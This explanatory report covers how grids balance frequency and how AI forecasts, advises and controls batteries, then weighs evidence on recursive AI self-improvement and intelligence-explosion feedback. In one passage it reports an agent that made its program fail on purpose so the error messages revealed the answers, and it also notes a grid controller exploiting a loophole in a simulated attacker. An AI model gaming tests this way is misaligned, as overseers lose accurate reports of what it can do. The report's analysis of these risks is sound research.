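Most power stations make electricity with heavy spinning generators, and all the generators on a shared grid turn in step. Their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America. If customers use more power than the generators supply, the extra energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises.

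NERC sets reliability standards for the North American grid. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) describes the stages that follow the sudden loss of a power station:

| Stage | Typical time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 0–12 seconds | Spinning machines give up energy, which slows the fall |
| Governors | Within seconds, up to a minute | Each generator detects the lower frequency and produces more |
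| Automatic generation control | 1–10 minutes | A control centre adjusts generators until the frequency is normal again |
| Reserves | 10 minutes to hours | Operators bring in other power stations and restore their safety margin |

A governor works like a car's cruise control and needs no outside instructions. At a typical setting, a frequency change of 3 hertz would call for a generator's full output, so a 500-megawatt generator would add about 50 megawatts if the frequency fell by 0.3 hertz, provided it had that much to spare. Governors stop the fall but do not bring the frequency back to 60 hertz.

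Automatic generation control does that. Most large grids consist of several areas, each responsible for its own balance. At least every six seconds, an area's control centre calculates its area control error, or ACE:

ACE = (NI_A − NI_S) − 10B(F_A − F_S) − I_ME

- NI_A is the actual net flow of power to neighbouring areas, and NI_S is the scheduled flow. Power flowing out counts as positive.
- F_A is the actual frequency and F_S the scheduled one.
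- B is the area's frequency bias, which sets how much it must help when the frequency is wrong. It is a negative number of megawatts per 0.1 hertz, so the 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz.
- I_ME corrects for errors in the meters and is usually close to zero.

In NERC's example, an area has agreed to buy 300 megawatts but is drawing 310. Its bias is −50, the frequency is 60.01 hertz and the meters are accurate:

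ACE = (−310 + 300) − 10 × (−50) × (60.01 − 60.00) = −10 + 5 = −5 megawatts.

The area should generate 5 megawatts more, even though the frequency is slightly high, because it is taking 10 megawatts too much from its neighbours. If the frequency were 59.99 hertz instead, the area control error (ACE) would be −15 megawatts, and the area would have to make up its own shortfall and help the other areas raise the frequency.

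Engineers developed this method in the middle of the twentieth century. NERC's *Standard BAL-005-0* (2005) required control centres to show their operators the ACE, the frequency and the power flows to neighbouring areas in real time. The system does not learn from its results. It applies the same formula each time, and people recalculate the bias each year. Because it changes the generators' output without changing itself, it does not count even as self-modification.

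### Four jobs for AI

AI can do several jobs around this machinery, and they differ mainly in who has the last word:

| Job | Question it answers | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | How much power will people need, and how much will wind, sun and rivers supply? | Whoever uses the forecast |
| Planning | What should companies build or connect? | Planners |
| Advising | What could the operator do now? | The operator |
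| Issuing commands | What should this equipment do now? | The software, within set limits |

Forecasting matters more as wind and solar power grow. In July 2026 a company on the Yalong River in Sichuan introduced an AI model for a 10-gigawatt group of hydro, wind and solar plants. The model forecasts river flow up to 60 days ahead, according to 经济参考报's *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026). In Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026), a manager at the company says the model cut the time needed for each river forecast and operating plan from one or two hours to about 10 minutes and improved accuracy by around 5%.

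PJM (2025), which runs the largest regional grid in the United States, announced a partnership on grid planning with Google and Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Applications to connect a power station to PJM's grid can run to 6,000 pages. Tapestry's HyperQ tool checks each application against the requirements and flags errors. This takes minutes instead of the usual weeks, according to Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*. PJM (2026) confirmed in April that it was using the tool. Google's *Our investment in AI-powered solutions for the electric grid* describes a larger aim of combining dozens of databases and planning tools into one model of PJM's network.

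Faster checking shortens only a small part of the wait for new power. If a project spends two years in review and three under construction, saving three weeks of checking shortens the total wait by about 1%.

Power companies regularly ask to take lines and generators out of service for maintenance, and operators have to make sure the grid can run without them. The California Independent System Operator has been trying a language-model tool called Genie, made by OATI, which gathers information from the operator's systems and recommends how to handle each request. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a pilot project to improve the handling of maintenance requests. These outages are planned and are not blackouts, although Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* calls the tool a way to "actively manage power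 outages with AI".

A system in the Chinese city of Hangzhou advises grid dispatchers during live operation. When a substation there was at risk of overloading on a hot day in August 2026, a dispatcher typed in the problem, and the system mapped the load and proposed ways to supply the district from elsewhere. 张, 张 and 张 (2026), in *迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员*, quote the dispatcher as saying that his team issues orders based on such plans at least half an hour sooner than if it worked them out by hand. The grid company also credits the system with an 18.2% increase in the power it can supply, but the article does not explain how the company measured this.

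### Software that commands batteries

The clearest use of learning software for direct control on electricity grids is in running batteries. Tesla's Autobidder, which has run the large Hornsdale battery in South Australia, forecasts electricity prices and decides when a battery should offer to charge, discharge or stand by. Tesla says Autobidder uses machine learning along with ordinary statistics and numerical optimisation.

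Suppose a battery can store 200 megawatt-hours and returns 85% of what it takes in. The software forecasts a price of $20 per megawatt-hour at noon and $120 in the evening. Charging costs $4,000, and selling the remaining 170 megawatt-hours would bring in $20,400. If the evening price is only $15, selling everything would lose $1,450. The software can guard against this by offering to sell only above a chosen price.

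The battery's owner decides how heavily Autobidder may use the battery, and the market operator decides which offers to accept. Autobidder can therefore control a battery without controlling the grid. Its forecasts may improve with more data, but this does not change the grid operator's rules.

In China, similar software controls equipment owned by members of the public. At a charging station in Chengdu, electric cars can sell power back to the grid at busy times. A virtual power plant is a program that manages many small devices as one. Once cars join one, AI schedules their charging and discharging within the limits each driver has set for range and battery level. Xinhua reports that China's virtual power plants could adjust 20.4 gigawatts of capacity in June 2026. That figure covers all the country's virtual power plants, regardless of how much AI they use.

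### Learning to Run a Power Network

A grid can have enough power in total and still fail because one line carries too much. If a line carrying 60 megawatts breaks and half of its flow moves to a neighbouring line that already carries 70, the second line then carries 70 + 0.5 × 60 = 100 megawatts. If that line's limit is 90, its protective equipment will eventually disconnect it, which shifts its flow onto other lines. A chain of such failures can black out a region.

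Since 2019, the French grid operator RTE and its partners have run competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs try to prevent blackouts on a simulated grid. The first grid had 20 lines and 5 generators, and one used in 2020 had 59 lines and 22 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022).

Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, describe the main 2020 competition. Each program had to keep a grid running through 24 separate test weeks, with a decision every five minutes. In one track, a simulated opponent disconnected busy lines at random times. In the other, the share of renewable energy varied. A program lost the week as soon as any customers lost power. It could take two kinds of action:

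- Change the network, by switching lines on or off or by rearranging the connections inside a substation. This is cheap.
- Change how much the generators produce. This is expensive.

Rearranging a substation's connections can redirect power without building anything, but the number of possible arrangements is very large. In a substation with two internal conductors and six connections, each connection can go to either conductor, which gives 2⁶, or 64, arrangements. Half are mirror images of the other half, so 32 are distinct. Ten such substations have 32¹⁰ combinations, about a million billion.

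A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, although its members had no background in power systems. They first cut the list of possible actions to 1,000 and trained a neural network to choose among them. Then they used an evolutionary method, varying the network's weights and favouring the versions that kept the grid running longest. This step raised the team's score by about 10 points, to 59 out of 100 in the track with the opponent. Doing nothing scored 0, and just completing every week would have scored 80.

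Even the best programs were far from reliable. In the track with the opponent, all of the top three failed in 9 of the 24 weeks. In one of those weeks, Baidu's program survived a severe attack by taking 20 actions in four hours, including sequences that Marot and colleagues consider too complex for a human operator to work out. It then failed after a later attack that a person could probably have handled. Marot and colleagues concluded that such a program would be better as an assistant than in charge of the grid.

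The competition also raised doubts about how much the learning contributed. A program that simply simulated 200 hand-picked actions and took the best one came second in the track with varying renewables. The learned programs also ran simulations before acting, so none relied on its neural network alone.

### Calling for help in time

To be an assistant, a program has to recognise when it is about to fail. The 2021 competition tested this. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) let programs send alarms to an imaginary operator with limited attention. Each alarm used one unit of attention, and the operator recovered 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three.

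An alarm was worth most if it came 35 minutes before a blackout, when the operator would still have time to study the problem. If the program failed after sending an alarm t minutes in advance, it scored

100 × (1 − |35 − t| / 25),

as long as t was between 10 and 60. An alarm 45 minutes ahead therefore scored 60, or about 40 if it named the wrong part of the grid. A blackout with no useful alarm cost 200 points. The scoring discouraged both constant alarms and silent failure, but people did not actually respond to any of the alarms, so it could not show whether they would have saved the grid.

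### Newer controllers and an old loophole

A program that used tree search won in 2022. It simulates an action, then possible next actions, and so on, much as a chess program looks several moves ahead. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, tested this approach on a small grid with 14 substations over simulated periods of 28 days:

| Controller | Average time before failure or the end |
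|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2.9 days |
| Search without learned guidance | 25.1 days |
| Best learned controller without tree search | 25.7 days |
| Best version with tree search | 27.6 days |

The result is impressive for a small grid, but search does most of the work even without a network to guide it.

The 2026 competition used a larger grid, with 118 substations and 186 lines. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, entered a controller with no learned decision rule. When lines are only close to their limits or slightly over them, it mostly adjusts generators, batteries and renewables, or does nothing. If it predicts that a line will otherwise reach at least 130% of its limit within 10 minutes, it goes through these steps:

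1. It collects possible actions from a library of useful substation arrangements and from calculations of how generators, batteries and renewables could help.
2. It simulates the next 10 minutes for each action.
3. It scores the results by overloading, wasted renewable energy and cost.
4. It takes the best action and adds others if the combination does better still.

The controller completed 189 of 208 test weeks and finished in the top five. It made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds. Krame Kadurha and colleagues had also tried adding learned parts. One that proposed actions had no detectable benefit, one that ranked them only matched the hand-written formula, and one that chose actions directly did worse after training than before.

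Part of the controller's success came from a loophole. The simulated opponent never attacks a region where one of its target lines is already out of service, so the controller tries to keep one such line disconnected in each region. In the team's tests, this cut attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed weeks from 679 to 706 out of 764. Krame Kadurha and colleagues point out that a real attacker could choose another target and take advantage of the missing line. EURISKO's fleet similarly benefited from loopholes in a war game's rules.

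### From the simulator to the control room

The programs that have reached real operators suggest actions. The makers of the 2022 winner turned it into a demonstration that recommends actions in less than a second, and the approach in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* leaves the final decision to the human operator. GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch grid company TenneT, offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the tool showed simple changes to substations could reduce congestion by 10–20%. GridOptions finds these changes with fast power-flow calculations and does not need a learned controller. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes it as leaving people in full control.

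Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026) consider it impractical to search in real time for the best arrangement of a grid's connections because there are so many possible arrangements. In *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, they propose choosing a small set in advance for different levels of wind and demand. Operators would also avoid the risk of relying on switching decisions that a program makes on the spot.

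By late 2026, no system described here was publicly known to have had authority to dispatch a whole public grid. The closest case is Lingxi, an AI model that had been running in the Shenzhen grid's control room for a year by September. Science and Technology Daily (2026) reports that it reduces the alarms one dispatcher has to watch from 750 a day to fewer than 50, and checks a switching order in seconds instead of half an hour. It also helps the local network restore supply after a fault ("self-healing"), which takes 1.5 minutes on average when it succeeds.

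When Lingxi's forecasts show that equipment may overload, the grid's management centre immediately asks virtual power plants for help, and their operators decide which chargers, air conditioners or batteries to adjust. The newspaper quotes a dispatcher who calls Lingxi an assistant, but it does not specify whether Lingxi sends switching commands itself or supplies a plan to older automation. At most, the model has some authority over faults and overloads in one city's network, which would be more than giving advice but much less than balancing a public grid.

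Other announcements are harder to assess. Xinhua's *China's Xiong'an New Area develops AI-based smart grid dispatching system* names the system but does not specify what it is allowed to order. A utility could also have given an AI system more authority without announcing it, so the lack of a known case is only moderate evidence that none exists.

There are good reasons to be cautious about letting AI issue commands, since a bad command can disconnect a city, while a bad recommendation only wastes some of an operator's time. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of such critical infrastructure. Zhu Jizhong of South China University of Technology and his colleagues propose introducing language-model agents in stages, starting with forecasting and accident analysis. According to China Science Daily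 (2026), people would still supervise even the final stage, in which agents coordinate the whole process.

### Sites with their own turbines

A company that generates its own electricity has to do some of the balancing itself. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has used gas turbines and Tesla batteries alongside a grid connection for its Colossus data centre in Memphis, because it wanted more power than the local utility could supply in time.

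Supply and demand are harder to balance on a small system. Suppose a site runs entirely on 200 megawatts of turbines with typical governors, and a training job pauses, cutting demand by 20 megawatts. Governors respond in proportion to the frequency error, so the frequency settles about 0.3 hertz too high. On a shared grid with 500,000 megawatts of such generators, the same pause would raise the frequency by about 0.0001 hertz. Batteries help at such a site because they can absorb a sudden surplus and fill a sudden gap.

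Conventional controllers can manage the turbines and batteries at an AI data centre. Governors adjust the turbines, the batteries' electronics respond to voltage and frequency, and a plant controller shares the load among the machines. A large language model would be too slow to replace them. GPT-6 Astra needed more than 18 seconds for each decision when it controlled a simulated robot, while a governor has to act within a few seconds. An owner could add a machine-learning forecast of the computers' demand. However, the presence of turbines next to an AI data centre is not evidence that the AI runs them.

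### Does AI manage the grid that powers it?

Taken literally, this claim means that a learning system balances supply and demand, or directs the flow of power, on the grid that supplies its own computers. The public evidence does not support that. Governors and automatic generation control balance the grid, and they work the same way whether the power goes to data centres or steelworks.

Machine-learning systems forecast supply, check plans and suggest actions for some public grids. They also control batteries and car chargers within limits that people set. Some data centres lower their own power use when the grid operator asks.

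The most plausible loop is on PJM's grid, which supplies northern Virginia, home to one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. Google's AI helps to connect new power stations to this grid. More electricity could allow more computing, which could help to train a better model for HyperQ. But HyperQ has already cut the time needed to check an application from weeks to minutes, so a better version could save only minutes more. Unless Tapestry's tools take over slower parts of the process, the feedback ratio is close to zero.

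## Comparing the cases with general self-improvement

HyperQ and Lingxi help to run electricity grids without changing themselves, while a Darwin Gödel Machine agent rewrites the same program that does the rewriting. The ten cases lie roughly between these extremes:

| Case | What changes | Who checks the change | Does it help make further changes? | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools for grids | Plans and settings for the grid | Mostly operators | Hardly at all | The formulas that balance the grid |
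| Conductor in data centres | Speed of computing jobs | The power meter | Slightly, as it learns to predict jobs | Its learning method |
| Walker S2 and Truss Links | Batteries or body parts | People | One robot helped to build another | The design of the parts |
| OpenClaw with MOSS | Notes, skills and program | A coding agent, then the owner | Hardly at all | The language model |
| Robots with a self-model | A simulation of the body | The robot's sensors | Yes, until the model fits the body | The method of building models |
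| EURISKO | Its rules | Simulated battles and Lenat | Apparently, but nobody measured it | A protected core |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its scaffold | Programming tests | Yes, moderately | Weights and search procedure |
| SEAL | Its weights | Questions with known answers | Yes, with shrinking gains | The training procedure |
| AlphaEvolve | Code and circuits that Gemini uses | Scoring functions and engineers | Very slightly | Most of the search procedure |
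| Claude and GPT at their makers | The next model | Researchers, tests and other models | Probably, by an unknown amount | People's control of the goals |

### Upkeep, better work and better improvement

When the Walker S2 changes its battery, it keeps itself running but is no better at its job afterwards. The same is true of Grey Walter's tortoises. Conductor and the grid tools do this kind of upkeep for a larger system by keeping its power use within limits.

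OpenClaw under MOSS, Google's cooling controller and the robots that learn the shape of their own bodies all improve at a task, but they don't get better at improving, or do so only briefly. Bongard's robot, for instance, got better at improving only until its self-model matched its body.

In EURISKO, the Darwin Gödel Machine, SEAL, AlphaEvolve and the laboratories' models, the part that improves also helps produce the next round of improvements.

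A single Truss Link robot can keep itself running by swapping a dead bar, get faster by picking up a walking stick, and then help to build the next robot. Classifying each change is therefore more useful than giving the whole machine one label.

### Which cases give a feedback ratio

Only the Darwin Gödel Machine has a feedback ratio, r, based on an experiment. Comparing it with a fixed improver gives an r of about 0.4. AlphaEvolve's r is about 0.003, but that figure depends on guesses about how much extra training improves the system.

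For MOSS, HyperQ and GPT-6 Astra's edits to Qwen, the ratio is at or near zero because the improver benefits little or not at all from its own work. SEAL's shrinking gains suggest a ratio below 1 but don't give a value.

There is no estimate for EURISKO or the robots, because nobody ran a suitable comparison over enough rounds. There is also no direct estimate for the laboratories' models, where feedback would matter most.

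### What general recursive improvement would require

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a test for recursive self-improvement that requires each system in a sequence to help produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. To pass this test in general and without human help, a machine would have to do several jobs that people still do in these cases.

One part of general self-improvement is choosing what to work on. EURISKO came closer to this than many later systems, since it added tasks to its own agenda, but Lenat picked the subjects. In October, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, though a company could have one that it hasn't disclosed. Their report for the research organisation RAND, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*,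 also found that laboratories don't systematically report how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

The machine would also have to judge its results without a ready-made test. SEAL needed reference answers and AlphaEvolve needed a scoring function. When Claude agents wrote two papers on open-ended questions in July, human reviewers rejected both. Even a good test may not be enough, because a capable agent can find a way around it. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that had to build a program for a task it could not solve honestly. The agent made the program fail on purpose so that the error messages contained the correct answers, then submitted those answers.

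General self-improvement would also require a system to change its own weights and design. Claude helps to train its successor, but people decide what goes into the training run. Qwen3.5-27B improved a copy of itself by editing the weights, but nobody has reported what happens when the edited copy makes the next edit. None of the weight-editing systems changed the basic design of the network.

The machine would eventually need more chips and electricity. AlphaEvolve and Conductor make better use of computers and power people have already paid for, but they can't obtain more. Money alone may not be enough to obtain more. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition caused at least 20 American data-centre projects to be cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

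The hardest requirement may be keeping the gains from shrinking. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples by taking the low-hanging ones. METR saw this pattern when it had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People who had worked on the same problem estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and its returns fell much more slowly.

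A machine that meets the first four requirements could work without people, but its progress would not necessarily accelerate. Progress could accelerate even in a laboratory where people still chose the goals, if AI made the rest of the work productive enough.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate each link in the feedback loop of AI research separately, because nobody can repeat two years of Anthropic's research with an old AI model as the assistant. In their basic model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms. They hold the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power fixed to find out whether AI alone could make progress accelerate.

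With their numbers, one trip around the loop goes like this:

1. Algorithms become 1% more efficient, so training a model of a given ability takes about 1% less computing power.
2. The next model therefore scores about 0.065 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. Each point on the index adds about 9% to research effort, so effort rises by 0.065 × 9%, or about 0.59%.
4. Each extra 1% of effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% better, so they improve by another 0.59%.

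The general condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

(return to research) × (effort gained per index point) × (index points gained from better algorithms) > 1,

and the current values give 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. This loop strength works much like the feedback ratio. If people permanently did enough extra research to make algorithms 1% better, AI would add 0.59%, then 0.34% and so on, for a total of about 2.4%.

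The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because they estimate that both have tripled each year. The 6.5 comes from how models' scores rise with the computing power used to train them, on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power.

The 9% is the weakest of the three numbers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point when spread over those 16 points. But they probably overestimated the gain, and they were describing Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8.

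Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold of 15% per point if switching from the older model to the newer one raised its research productivity by 15%. Compounded over 16 points, that gain would make researchers more than nine times as productive.

The other numbers could also move the result across the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year, which would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and the loop strength to 1.2. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows AI spending for the median OpenAI researcher rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.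 If algorithms are improving no faster despite this extra effort, the return to research is below 1.

In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose." The result suggests that the feedback is substantial but probably still below the threshold.

Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a much larger gap. In the model above, that would mean a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, with researchers only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive as they were before coding agents. This range is more pessimistic than Anthropic's survey, but it overlaps with the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey. Naam has long doubted that machines designing machines would be a radical change. According to *When Machines Improve Machines* (2020), his reason was that people already use their latest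 technology for such work.

### The case that an explosion could be close

Some people with access to the laboratories' unpublished results expect the threshold to be crossed soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same month that AI models would soon be able to improve themselves without human intervention. Both companies benefit if investors believe this, but Pachocki also said he expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons.

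Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed version of the argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI compressing years of progress into months or less.

Their argument starts from a company's ability to copy an AI that does research. If a model matched human experts and cost no more to run than today's models, a leading company could use its existing computers to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs now. Better software would then enlarge this workforce almost immediately by making each copy more capable or cheaper to run, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build.

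Automation also strengthens the feedback, because a better model speeds up only the research that AI does. The speedup is therefore much larger when AI does all of the research than when it does a tenth. This makes a loop strength of 0.59 today a poor guide to its value in two years.

With full automation, software that is 1% more efficient lets a company run 1% more AI researchers on the same computers. The loop strength then equals the return to research. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of this return between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They also write it as r, although it is a different quantity from the feedback ratio. Combining these estimates with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues gives the following loop strengths:

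| Return to research | AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive | 4 times as productive | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 | 0.73 | 1.11 | 1.9 |

The first column of results uses Kwa's best guess for Anthropic's researchers, and the second uses the researchers' own estimate. Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1 today. With full automation, even the lowest return reaches that threshold if nothing else holds the research back. Under that condition, Chan and colleagues calculate that returns of 1.2 to 1.9 would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

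The source that Cunningham and colleagues cite also says that the threshold has not been reached, and that newer systems are probably getting close. Because they cite it, this agreement is not independent support for their calculation.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which AI raises economic output and the extra money pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to unlimited growth within six years. This requires little automation outside software, but it depends on AI doing all the software research first.

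Doubts about what AI can do have often proved wrong. In 2025 Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, told Transformer for *When AI starts writing itself* that AI models were "very far" from doing fairly simple software engineering tasks on their own. Within a year, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. Arguments about what research needs besides AI labour have held up better, and the most important concerns computing power.

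### Can research labour replace computing power?

An AI researcher with a new idea usually has to test it by training a model. A million AI researchers would have far more ideas, but if the company had no more chips than before, they would have to share the same computers for their experiments. They might choose better experiments or learn more from each one, but people disagree about how far that could make up for the lack of extra chips.

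The elasticity of substitution, σ, which Kwa used for code, can also measure how easily research labour replaces computing power. Let L be the growth in labour and E the growth in computing power for experiments. If both matter equally at the start, research output grows by a factor of

(½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

At σ = 1, this becomes the square root of L × E. If computing power stays the same, more labour has these effects:

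| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the output | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

If σ is 0.5, no amount of AI labour can more than double research output. If σ is 2, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies output by 266. Greenblatt's formula for the speed of progress assumes a σ of 1, which gives a result between these two.

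Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive because the answer depends on how large an experiment has to be. Chan and colleagues interpret the data to mean that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

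The evidence on that condition is mixed. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and AI might learn to do this better. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for work other than final training runs. This shows that experiments use a lot of computing, but it doesn't show whether they could have used less.

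Better algorithms may also need more computing before they are of any use. A study by Gundlach and others found that algorithmic efficiency improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with two formulas for capability C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training computing:

| | C = A × T | C = (the smaller of A and T) × T |
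|---|---|---|
| A = 10, T = 10 | 100 | 100 |
| A = 1,000, T = 10 | 10,000 | 100 |

Under the second formula, an AI that made its algorithms a hundred times better would gain nothing until it got more chips. But the past may not predict this case well, because companies expected more chips every year and so had little reason to look for algorithms that suit small training runs. An AI with a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to look for such algorithms, and might find them.

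A laboratory could settle much of this by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI agents could replace some of the researchers to reduce the cost. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Time, and progress outside AI research

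Even with enough computing power, each generation of AI takes time to produce. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can last three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that capability can't grow without limit in a finite time unless the time per generation quickly approaches zero. If the first generation took three months and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit into six months, because 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on adds up to 6. If every generation took three months, only eight would fit into two years.

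Growth could still be faster than exponential in that case, and eight large steps in two years might be more than governments could keep up with. The limit Ord describes rules out the most extreme explosion but not a dangerous one. Companies can also keep improving a finished model with further training, which takes less time than starting again, although nobody knows how far that can go.

The two papers also leave open how much an acceleration in AI research would spread to other work. The loop needs only the ability to do AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate first in areas such as software and mathematics, where a system can check its own answers quickly. Chan and colleagues see the same difficulty in the supply of training data. Internet text will probably grow too slowly to support even the current pace beyond 2028, so models increasingly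 learn from their own attempts at problems they can check. In biology, a model may have to wait weeks for a laboratory result to learn whether it was right.
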